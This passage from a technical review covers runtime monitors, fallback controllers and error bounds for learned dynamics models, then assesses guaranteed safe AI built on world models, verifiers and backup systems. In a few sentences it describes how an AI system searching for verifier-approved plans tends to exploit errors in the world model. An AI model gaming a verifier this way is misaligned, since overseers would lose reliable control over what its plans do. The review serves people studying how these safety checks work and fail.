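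Detection can be slow in practice. For learned models of a system with several interacting parts, *Learning Unknown Interdependencies for Decentralized Root Cause Analysis in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports an average of 131 minutes to the first false alarm and 52.5 minutes to detect an attack. A higher threshold made false alarms less frequent.

When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. If one run in 1,000 fails and the monitor raises false alarms in 1% of the others, there are about ten false alarms for every real failure. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring a monitor's precision at the failure rate expected in use and counting false alarms per hour of operation.

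### Monitors for learned dynamics

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, applied a CUSUM test with k = 0.5 and h = 8 to the prediction loss of a simulated walking robot's world model. When gravity suddenly doubled, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later in three runs, with no false alarm beforehand. The system then discarded its old training data and learned the new dynamics. When this reset began exactly at the change, the robot's score fell from about 900 to an average of 323 over the next 30,000 frames, then rose to an average of 459 over the following 60,000. The method is useful for regaining performance, but a machine that must not fall needs a fallback controller while it relearns.

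Gradual changes are harder to detect. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) added a growing error to the sensor readings of four simulated robots, which changed the measurements but not the robots' dynamics. On a two-legged robot, the detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes that had almost no drift. A one-legged robot fell about 25 steps after a moderate drift began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. This robot also fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift. Larger networks made more accurate predictions but did not detect smaller drifts.

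None of the detectors detected a drift that oscillated around zero. Hong concludes that such drift leaves no trace in the prediction error, but the comparison with growing drift is uneven. At the highest strength tested, the growing error would reach 350 by the end of an episode, while the oscillating error never exceeded 0.5.

Other monitors check a safety argument directly. A barrier certificate is a function that proves a system safe if the function's value satisfies a certain inequality along every trajectory. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests this inequality on observed trajectories, without a model of the dynamics. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs. Among 180 faulty runs, stopping the system at the alarm reduced the number that left the safe set from 83 to 19.

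*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) describes a monitor that retrains its model during operation and uses adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the predicted sets after misses and narrows them after successes. This caught more violations, and caught them earlier, but with somewhat lower precision. The guarantee of adaptive conformal prediction holds under any distribution shift, but only as a long-run average, so misses can cluster just after a shift.

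### When the fallback controller can recover

*Towards Safe World Models* does not count detection "without a timely and available response" as evidence of protection. Recovery is guaranteed only if the monitor detects the violation in time, the switch happens before the state leaves the recoverable set, and that set is correct for the plant.

Suppose the engineer in the scalar example adds a control input u of at most 0.5 in either direction, so the plant is ẋ = −x + x³ + u. For positive x, the strongest inward push is u = −0.5. The plant then moves inward only if x³ − x < 0.5, which holds for positive x below about 1.19. By symmetry, the control input can bring the plant back only from |x| below about 1.19.

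Without control, a plant at 1.05 reaches 1.19 after 0.58 units of time. The monitor that checks every 0.1 units raises the alarm when the state is 1.062, and the fallback controller brings the state back. A monitor that needed 0.6 units of time to distinguish the failure from noise would be too late.

The fitted model, ẋ = −0.85x + u, returns to zero from any state, even without control. If the safety limit is |x| ≤ 2, an engineer who relies on this model will conclude that every state within the limit is recoverable. A Simplex system built on that conclusion could let the complex controller take the plant to 1.9 before switching. There the plant moves outward at a rate of 4.46 even with the full inward push. Even from 1.2, the plant reaches infinity in about 1.3 time units despite the same push. The monitor would correctly report that the model had failed, but the switching rule would have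 relied on the same model.

The fallback controller therefore needs a recoverable set that does not depend on the model being right everywhere. The simplest choice is the valid domain, [−0.5, 0.5]. The error there is at most 0.05, so the full push moves the plant inward at a rate of at least 0.875 at either end.

Using a larger set requires knowing more about the error. If the engineer knows from physics that the slope of the error is at most 4.17 up to |x| = 1.2, the error at a positive x beyond 0.5 is at most 0.05 + 4.17(x − 0.5). The model's inward pull and the control add up to 0.85x + 0.5, which exceeds this bound as long as x is below 0.76. Inside this set the plant moves outward at a rate of at most 1, whatever the complex controller does within the input limits. With a check every 0.1 units of time and the same sensor noise, the monitor has to switch once a reading exceeds 0.66. This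 gives up much of the true recoverable set, but the guarantee holds for the plant.

In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) address this problem for machines that suffer physical damage. They point out that the original Simplex design can fail when the dynamics change, because its recoverable set comes from the old model. Their monitor estimates how far the plant deviates from a known linear model. The system switches if the estimate passes a threshold or the state is about to leave the recoverable set, which they calculate with an allowance for damage. The proof assumes known limits on the size and slope of the deviation, a minimum time between failures, and working sensors and actuators.

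*Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared sensing, model or timing failures can invalidate both the monitor and the fallback controller. If the main and fallback controllers share a position sensor that is stuck at 0.3, for example, both will act on the same false position.

Engineers can also learn the recoverable set. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trains a network to predict whether a balancing controller can still keep a walking robot from falling. In simulation, the monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking and predicted every fall. Under the hardest pushes, a high-confidence prediction came on average 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. The paper's forecast of fewer failures on real hardware assumes that the real robot's dynamics lie well within the range used in training.

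## What have hardware experiments shown?

Most of the experiments described so far ran in simulation, where the "plant" is another set of equations. A physical machine also has worn parts, delays and air currents that are missing from the simulator, so it tests more directly whether a guarantee carries over. The table describes two hardware experiments and a cart-and-pendulum study that ran entirely in simulation, although its abstract refers to the "actual system".

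| Machine | States | Model | Source of the error bound | Physical runs shown | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 2 | Physics equation plus a learned correction | Set by hand, or a Gaussian process | 4 flights | Repeated ground strikes in one flight, none in the other three |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 5 | Discrete-time neural network | Set by hand | 1 run | Reached the goal |
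| Cart and pendulum | 4 | Discrete-time neural network | Prediction errors in simulation | None | No displayed state certified |

Neither hardware experiment computed its reachable sets from a neural ODE. The robot arm experiment came closest, using a neural ODE to train a low-level controller.

### A quadrotor learning to fly near the ground

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, let quadrotors learn to follow a changing target altitude without hitting the floor or the ceiling, 2.8 metres up. Their model has two states, the altitude h and the vertical speed v:

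ḣ = v, v̇ = ku + c + d(h, v)

Here u is the motor thrust, from 0 to 1, and c includes gravity. The values of k and c came from running the motors on the ground and reading the change in weight from a scale. The unknown term d is the model's error in the acceleration.

Given a bound on the error d, the software solves a game in which the safety controller steers the quadrotor away from the floor and ceiling while the error, treated as an adversary, pushes it toward them. The solution is a function V, which one can read as the smallest clearance the controller can guarantee from each state. The safe set contains exactly the states where V is at least zero. The learning controller may do anything inside this set, and the safety controller takes over at its edge, as in the Simplex architecture.

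A wider error bound makes the safety controller act earlier. Suppose the model predicts that full thrust slows a falling quadrotor by 5 m/s². From a speed of 2 m/s, it would stop within 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.4 metres. If the error may be as large as 1.5 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration is only 3.5 m/s², and the controller has to act 0.57 metres above the floor. If the model is exact, the quadrotor then stops 0.17 metres above the floor.

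In one flight, the learning controller started with all its parameters at zero, so the quadrotor fell at first. At the edge of the safe set, the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learning controller could make the quadrotor climb, and after about 60 it roughly tracked the target height, which alternated between 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The error bound was fixed at ±1.5 m/s², about 15% of gravitational acceleration.

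### Near-failures and ground strikes

In another flight, Fisac and colleagues replaced the fixed bound with one learned as the quadrotor flew. After 10 seconds of data, a Gaussian process gave a 95% interval for the error at each state, and the software computed a new safe set in about 2 seconds. This set was too permissive. The quadrotor soon measured errors close to the edge of the learned interval, and the safety controller stepped in several times to keep it away from the ground. A set computed from 20 seconds of data was smaller, and the controller did not step in this way again.

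An online check of the error bound triggered the interventions. As new measurements arrive, the Gaussian process updates its estimate of the error, and the software calculates the probability that the true error still lies inside the old interval. This probability starts at 95%. If the uncertainty stays the same, it falls to 83% when new data move the estimate by one standard deviation and to 48% when they move it by two. When the probability drops below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the quadrotor is well inside the safe set.

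The hardest test used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed error bound of 2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, the experimenters switched on a fan on the ground, angled slightly upward. Holding position against the airflow used some of the motors' capacity, which disturbed the vertical motion. Without the online check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air, including when its target led there a second time.

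With an error bound of 2 m/s², the safety controller in the earlier example starts braking 0.67 metres above the floor. If a disturbance reduces braking by 3 m/s², the quadrotor needs 1 metre to stop, so it hits the floor at about 1.2 m/s even though the controller does what the proof requires.

The two flights provide the clearest evidence for online model checks among these hardware experiments, because they differed only in the check. But the fan's effect grew gradually as the quadrotor descended, so it showed up in the measurements early enough for the quadrotor to climb.

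### What the quadrotor's guarantee covered

Fisac and colleagues prove that it is enough for the error bound in these flights to hold on one surface where V has a constant non-negative value, rather than everywhere. A quadrotor inside that surface can't cross it while the safety controller is active, just as the plant in the scalar example can't leave [−0.5, 0.5] if it moves inward at both ends.

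The probability that the bound holds on a whole surface is hard to calculate, because the surface contains infinitely many states and the numerical methods available at the time could handle about 25 at once. In the flights, the software therefore checked only the current state. This check makes it likely that V doesn't fall at that moment, but it doesn't give a probability that the quadrotor stays safe for a whole flight. The 95% intervals also apply to each state separately, so the learned bound may well be wrong somewhere even if the Gaussian process describes the error correctly.

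The guarantee also covers only vertical motion. An on-board controller handled the sideways motion and the tilt. A standard quadrotor model has 12 states, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations scale poorly to more states, though they point to ways of splitting a large system into smaller ones. An external motion-capture system measured the position, which removed most of the difficulties with noisy or missing measurements.

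### A robot arm that plans with a neural network

Shen and Chou used their reachability tool, which runs on graphics processors, to plan how a robot arm should push a T-shaped object to a goal. The five states are the object's position and angle and the two coordinates of the cylinder that pushes it. A neural network with three hidden layers of 96 units, trained on data from a physics simulator, predicts the next state.

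The planner compares many sequences of pushes. It computes reachable sets for each sequence and penalizes the sequence if the sets enter a forbidden region or become too large. The penalty doesn't rule such plans out, so the chosen plan is proven safe, even for the network, only if its sets avoid the forbidden region entirely. On the physical arm, the planner ran about ten times per second. Shen and Chou show one successful run and call the hardware evaluation qualitative, but don't report whether the real object stayed inside the predicted sets.

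They state that their guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics". The predicted sets allow for a chosen amount of uncertainty about the current state, but this doesn't necessarily cover model errors that recur at every step. If the network predicts that the object stays still but it really slides by 0.01 at each step, a starting set with a radius of 0.05 covers five steps of drift. After that, the object may be outside the predicted sets. Frequent replanning helps because each new plan starts from a fresh measurement.

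Pushing is also a hard case for a smooth network. An object stays still while the pusher is a millimetre away and starts to move as soon as they touch. A network that smooths out this change makes its largest errors around first contact, where accuracy matters most. Shen and Chou list contact among the open problems for their method.

They suggest adding a calibrated error bound, for instance with conformal prediction. This looks practical for the arm because the 59 runs needed for 95% coverage with 95% confidence would take about an hour at one run per minute. However, the bound might no longer hold if the planner changed.

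The tightness measurements come from simulation. For a simulated quadrotor, the sets computed with a discrete-time network typically had 1.3 times the volume found by dense sampling, and 1.9 times over a horizon five times as long. For a neural controller acting on continuous-time equations, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 18.6 as the horizon lengthened. The 18.6 figure excludes the 42% of calculations that ended in sets of infinite volume. Splitting the starting set into eight parts lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%. Verifying a neural ODE also requires a continuous-time calculation, so long horizons may be a problem there too.

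### A guarantee too weak to fail

A test can also end without violations because the method guaranteed nothing. Ten Voorde (2024), in *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, trained networks to predict how a cart moves while a controller balances a pole on it. The thesis compares the networks with what it calls the "actual system", a simulation based on a laboratory machine. Each network predicts a rate of change and multiplies it by a time step of 0.1 seconds, so it amounts to a neural ODE solved with Euler's method.

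The method divides the four-dimensional state space into 25,600 cells and bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other. To represent model error, it adds normally distributed noise based on the network's errors on test data. The cart and pole had to reach a target region within 20 steps without leaving the permitted range.

In the slice of the state space that ten Voorde displays, the method certified no cell as meeting this requirement with a probability of at least 95%. In repeated simulations, however, many of these cells met it almost every time, both for the network and for the simulated machine. The main problem was that the bounds on the network's output were too loose, especially for the cart's position and the pole's angle. The network's accuracy mattered less, since its results closely matched those of the simulated machine.

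In a second experiment, the software had to choose among three controllers to bring the cart to the centre. Starting from the displayed cells, its choices succeeded at most 38% of the time in simulation, and none of the plotted runs reached the target. Building the probability bounds took 77 minutes. The method again certified nothing, so no run could have contradicted a guarantee.

### How much a clean record can show

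The reasoning behind the figure of 59 calibration runs also applies to safety trials. If n independent trials produce no violation, the highest failure rate p that the data leave open at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

At that rate, a clean record would have a probability of only 5%.

| Trials without a violation | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
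| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single successful run, such as the robot arm's, rules out very few possible failure rates, and it is even weaker evidence if the researchers could pick it from several attempts. A system that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. With 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is 13.9% if there are no violations and 21.6% if there is one.

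As in conformal calibration, the trials must be independent and resemble later use, and one long flight counts as a single trial. Twenty flights in one afternoon share the same room, air and rotors, so the 13.9% figure may not hold in other conditions.

An engineer can't test an error bound on the recordings used to set it. Reachset-conformant identification, which researchers have applied to physical robots, fits the model's uncertainty to cover the recordings, so none of them can violate the bound. If the engineer adjusts only a single disturbance limit, the rank argument from conformal prediction still applies. After 20 independent recordings, a new run exceeds the limit with an average probability of at most 1/21, or 4.8%.

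### Margins, models and mild tests

Counting crashes discards much of the information in a trial. The guarantee is that the machine stays in a computed set, and a machine can leave that set without hitting anything. Experimenters can learn more by recording how close the measured error came to its bound. Suppose the bound is 1.5 m/s² and 20 flights produce no violation. If the largest measured error was 0.3 m/s², the margin is wide, but if it was 1.45 m/s², the next flight may well exceed the bound. Judged only by the number of violations, both records give the same 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate, 13.9% per flight. Preferring the first record depends on judging that errors five times larger than any seen so far are unlikely.

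The flight that began with a fall probably succeeded largely because its margin was wide. The two-state model only had to predict vertical acceleration to within 1.5 m/s², a bound that Fisac and colleagues call conservative. When they replaced this margin with one learned from 10 seconds of data, the quadrotor depended on the online check. They didn't repeat that flight with the check turned off, so the quadrotor might have stayed off the ground without it. In the fan experiment, which does include this comparison, a margin that was ample in still air was not enough.

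Testing under mild conditions can make a certified system look better than it is, because an ordinary one would also pass. In simulation, Shen and Chou compared their planner with one that ignored reachable sets and used an ordinary network. Their success rates were similar with small or no disturbances and differed clearly only with large ones. In one example, the ordinary planner placed the pusher too close to the object, touched it by accident and never recovered. A successful hardware run would be stronger evidence for the reachable sets if a planner without them regularly failed the same task under the same disturbances.

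## What do these results imply for guaranteed safe AI built on world models?

Some AI safety researchers want similar guarantees for advanced AI systems, which may affect laboratories, markets and power grids. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. They want developers to provide a quantitative safety guarantee that meets standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

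### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guarantee comes from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if they pass verification. In one example, an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease.

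A reachability proof about a neural ODE has the same structure, with the neural ODE as the world model and the unsafe region as the specification. But no reachability tool checks Dalrymple and colleagues' further requirement that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate those effects conservatively.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit world model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and a neural ODE belongs here. Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models that people can test against known science, and at level 3 human experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 is a model proven to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every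 possible world.

Level 4 would close the soundness gap by proof, much as neural abstractions do when the true equations are known. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to infer from data.

### Where the soundness gap lies

The argument for trusting such a guarantee has four premises:

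1. The world model allows every relevant effect that the AI system can really have.
2. The specification excludes every effect that people would find unacceptable.
3. The AI system meets the specification in every case that the world model allows.
4. The system in use is the one that the proof describes.

If all four premises are true, the system has no unacceptable effects. The verifier establishes only that the system is safe according to the model. The soundness gap lies in the premise that the model allows everything that can really happen, which computation inside the model cannot test.

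Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how a guarantee could account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000, and showing with 95% confidence that the model is this accurate would take roughly 300,000 independent trials without an error.

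For the formula to hold, ε must also bound the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred so far. Suppose every 1,000-step run contains exactly one error, which is equally likely to occur at any step. The chance of an error at each step is then 0.001, but the chance of a run without errors is zero, not the 37% that the formula gives.

### Sets of models and distributions over models

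Verifying against many models at once is one way to allow for model error. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model can return a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A differential inclusion similarly allows a set of derivatives at each state. Because nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all.

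A larger set of possible behaviours is more likely to include what actually happens, but it is harder to prove anything about all of them. A self-driving car that has to be safe whatever pedestrians do, including jumping in front of it, can hardly move. If its designers exclude such behaviour, the proof holds only if pedestrians don't do it.

A probability distribution over models is less demanding, because unlikely models have little effect on the result. But the result depends on probabilities that the data may be unable to correct. The two plants described earlier behave identically between −0.5 and 0.5, but when started at 1.3, one stays below 2 and the other diverges. If the engineer initially gives the diverging plant a probability of 1%, no number of recordings from the shared interval will change it, because they are equally likely under both plants. For a start at 1.3, the verifier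 would report a 1% chance of failure, but the real plant fails either always or never. Verifying against a set containing both plants would correctly produce no safety certificate.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, and hope that Bayesian methods will help. They expect that with more computation, neural networks can approximate the correct distribution over models more closely. But even a perfect computation would give 1% in this example.

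### Which lessons carry over?

Engineers have drawn several lessons about learned models from work on small plants. The table separates what they have proved or observed from what they have to extrapolate for much larger world models.

| Lesson | Proved or observed | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about the real system needs an error bound and a valid domain | Systems that match every recording can differ elsewhere, whatever their size | The valid domain of a learned model of an open environment would be small |
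| Worst-case bounds need a regularity assumption and dense data | Proved for any number of dimensions, and used in simulation with up to 14 state and input variables | Large systems have too little exploitable structure to make up for missing data |
| Statistical bounds can fail when the controller changes | Proved by small counterexamples, and observed in simulated planners | More capable AI systems would find more of the model's errors |
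| With a latent state, the specification needs checking too | Observed in robots and simulations | Concepts such as harm would cause the same problem |

The usual regularity assumption limits how quickly the model's error can change from one state to another. It suits physical systems better than software, where changing one character of a password can turn a refusal into full access, and testing some wrong passwords doesn't reveal the right one. Engineers who model software therefore have to use its code, which they can read. Even in a physical system, the number of samples needed to cover a region grows very quickly with the number of variables, so a model with thousands of variables would need sources of knowledge besides samples.

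The dependence on the controller is probably the most serious problem for AI. Dalrymple and colleagues object to relying on tests because this requires assuming that conditions in use will resemble those tested, and a powerful AI system will create new conditions. The same objection applies to a world model whose error bound comes from recordings. An AI system that searches for plans that pass verification also tends to select plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly, as in model exploitation. A worst-case bound still covers such plans, provided the real system stays in the domain where the bound is valid.

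In a small plant, the specification is usually simple, such as keeping x below 2. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider specifications in which neural networks connect human concepts to physical states. Errors in those networks, like errors in the classifiers that label latent states as safe or unsafe, matter as much as errors in the dynamics. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact needed to choose a safe action. A model trained only to do a task well may therefore discard information needed to check the specification.

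### Does the model have to be precise?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that proofs apply to symbolic descriptions of the world, not to the world itself. Despite enormous investment, no self-driving car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Proving that a new virus is harmless might require simulating whole human bodies for years, starting from measurements that nobody can make. Even a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser may not describe the actual machine, which could contain a faulty part or a hidden modification.

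Defenders reply that the model has to be sound but need not be precise. A model that puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. They suggest that one could prove a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins might let it into a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that is acceptable for a cautious filter. They consider the approach unsuited to chatbots and better suited to areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains.

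Results on small plants support the defenders' logic. In the scalar example, a crude straight-line model with an error bound of 0.05 is enough to prove that the plant never leaves [−0.5, 0.5]. But someone has to know that the bound is true. For the virus, that requires a test that never misses a dangerous protein, including proteins unlike any studied before. If the test is a network trained on known proteins, its error bound has all the problems of a neural ODE's. A bound wide enough to be safe may also be too wide to prove anything, as with the simulated cart and pole, where the method certified none of the displayed states.

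Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. The second, stronger answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly, so that other people can challenge them.

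The guarantee depends on the model, so the system still needs monitoring to test whether the model fits. This answers another criticism, that a system whose safety was really guaranteed would not need monitoring. Dalrymple and colleagues propose such monitoring, with a trustworthy backup system that takes over when observations contradict the model. They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited time and then requiring a new proof. In the fan experiment, an online check of this kind kept a quadrotor from hitting the ground. The quadrotor could climb away from the fan, but no backup system can recall a released pathogen or a published secret, so for harms like these the model has to be right before the system acts.

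### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, originally planned to pay for a dedicated team to develop specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explained that the agency had stopped selecting that team because general AI systems had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive anyway.

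ARIA decided instead to expand the toolkit beyond control systems for physical equipment to software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He said the new applications were added because results come faster in information technology and because people will need tools to oversee AI systems that do long research tasks on their own. ARIA does not attribute the change to any difficulty in bounding the errors of world models.

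In May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, described its revised form in *Safeguarded AI*. It moves £18 million from training AI models to building tools. She says the direction also changed because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

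The programme now starts with secure software, where the soundness gap is easier to narrow. A program's source code largely determines what it does, so a verifier can work from the code instead of from recordings. The remaining assumptions concern the compiler, the hardware and what an attacker can do. As practical evidence, Ammann cites an earlier American programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. That result is encouraging for secure software, but it provides little evidence about proofs based on learned models of physical or social systems.

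The revised plan still includes physical systems, such as energy networks and medical devices. For these, Ammann describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup, and planning tools whose guarantees hold relative to a formal model. As AI systems take over finding proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme plans tools to help them find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. She also says further work is needed on the critics' question about the DNA synthesiser, which is how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them.

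She suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness for some scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics. A consistent model, such as the fitted line −0.85x, does not contradict itself but can still be wrong about the world.

### World models written as code

People can inspect the rules of a world model if it is a readable program, which they cannot do with a network's weights. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn plain-English rules into a program that computes the next state. Their software accepts the program if it has the right format and runs on test cases without breaking stated constraints. A second language model can also review the program.

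They tested this on three small simulated worlds, including a hospital triage queue and a software project with a task backlog. The generated programs matched the true rules at every step of all 24 20-step runs. A language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one error in every run. A small network trained on 10,000 examples failed every test outside its training range, while the programs passed them all.

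This comparison favours the programs, because the language model that wrote them was given the rules, while the network had to infer them from examples. The "true" worlds were short programs, so the experiment resembles cases where engineers know a plant's equations. "Verified" here means only that a program passed the checks. Schwoebel and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind the software, state that this does not prove that the program matches the real dynamics. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, they all passed the checks, although none was right in every branch.

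A program's predictions do not drift from its own rules over a long run, which removes one source of error. The remaining error, as Schwoebel and colleagues say, lies in the rules people wrote down and in the translation of observations into the program's variables. For a physical machine, that includes most of the soundness gap. If the engineer in the scalar example wrote ẋ = −0.85x as a program, it would pass any reasonable check between −0.5 and 0.5 and still be wrong at 1.2. However, an expert reading the program might notice the missing cubic term, which would be much harder to detect from a network's weights.

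### Learned models that come with an error estimate

Many environments have no rules that anyone could write down, so their models have to be learned. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that a learned world model should come with a continuously updated estimate of how much it differs from the real environment. The verifier would then certify both the specification and the quality of the model.

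Delgrange illustrates the need with a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data included no forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified, which amounts to enforcing a valid domain. Delgrange says that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume either that the data distribution stays fixed or that the robot has already explored everything. Taking the shortcut violates both assumptions.

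One method he wants to build on keeps every world model that is plausible given the data, and changes the robot's behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. This is close to set-membership identification. The method needs a lot of data and does not yet scale beyond problems with few states. His paper is a research agenda without experiments, so it is evidence that researchers recognise the problem but not that they can solve it.

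*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, draws a related distinction between physics-based and learned simulators. Developers can state the conditions under which a physics-based simulator's equations are valid. A learned simulator relies on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises, which are harder to check. According to the survey, a model used to judge an AI system provides good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of that system. This matters for guaranteed safe AI because its supporters expect AI to help write the world models. If the same AI system proposes a plan and writes the model used to check it, one mistake can affect both.

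### Searching for a model's errors

A learned world model of chess can be tested against known rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on records of chess games without giving them the rules. They call a network sound if it replies to every legal sequence of moves with a legal move. To find violations, they had each network play Black against an opponent that chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

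None of the 24 networks was sound. The table gives the share of games in which each of two networks trained in the standard way on random legal games made an illegal move.

| How White's moves were chosen | 500,000 training games | 10 million training games |
|---|---|---|
| By the network itself, with illegal moves corrected | 42% | 17% |
| At random | 95% | 67% |
| To provoke an illegal reply | 99.6% | 97% |

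Training on twenty times as much data cut failures by more than half when the network chose both sides' moves, but hardly helped against an opponent looking for mistakes. A developer who tested the network trained on more data only on its own games would have greatly underestimated how easily it fails. The last row is more relevant to a world model that has to check the plans of a capable AI system. The networks were fairly small, with 86 million parameters each, and larger ones might do better.

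A safety proof also needs a different kind of soundness from the one tested in this experiment. A chess network counts as sound if everything it produces is possible under the rules, whereas a world model used in a proof must allow everything that is possible in reality, and may allow impossible things too. A chess network that only ever produced one legal reply would pass Balogh and Jelasity's test, but a proof based on it would not cover the other moves an opponent could make. Balogh and Jelasity point out that, even for some simple formal languages, no method can learn from examples alone to produce all the valid sequences and no others. A safety proof does not need a model that exact, but a model that allows every sequence cannot be used to rule out any accident. A useful model therefore has to exclude some possibilities, and people need a reason beyond the examples to believe that those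 cannot happen.
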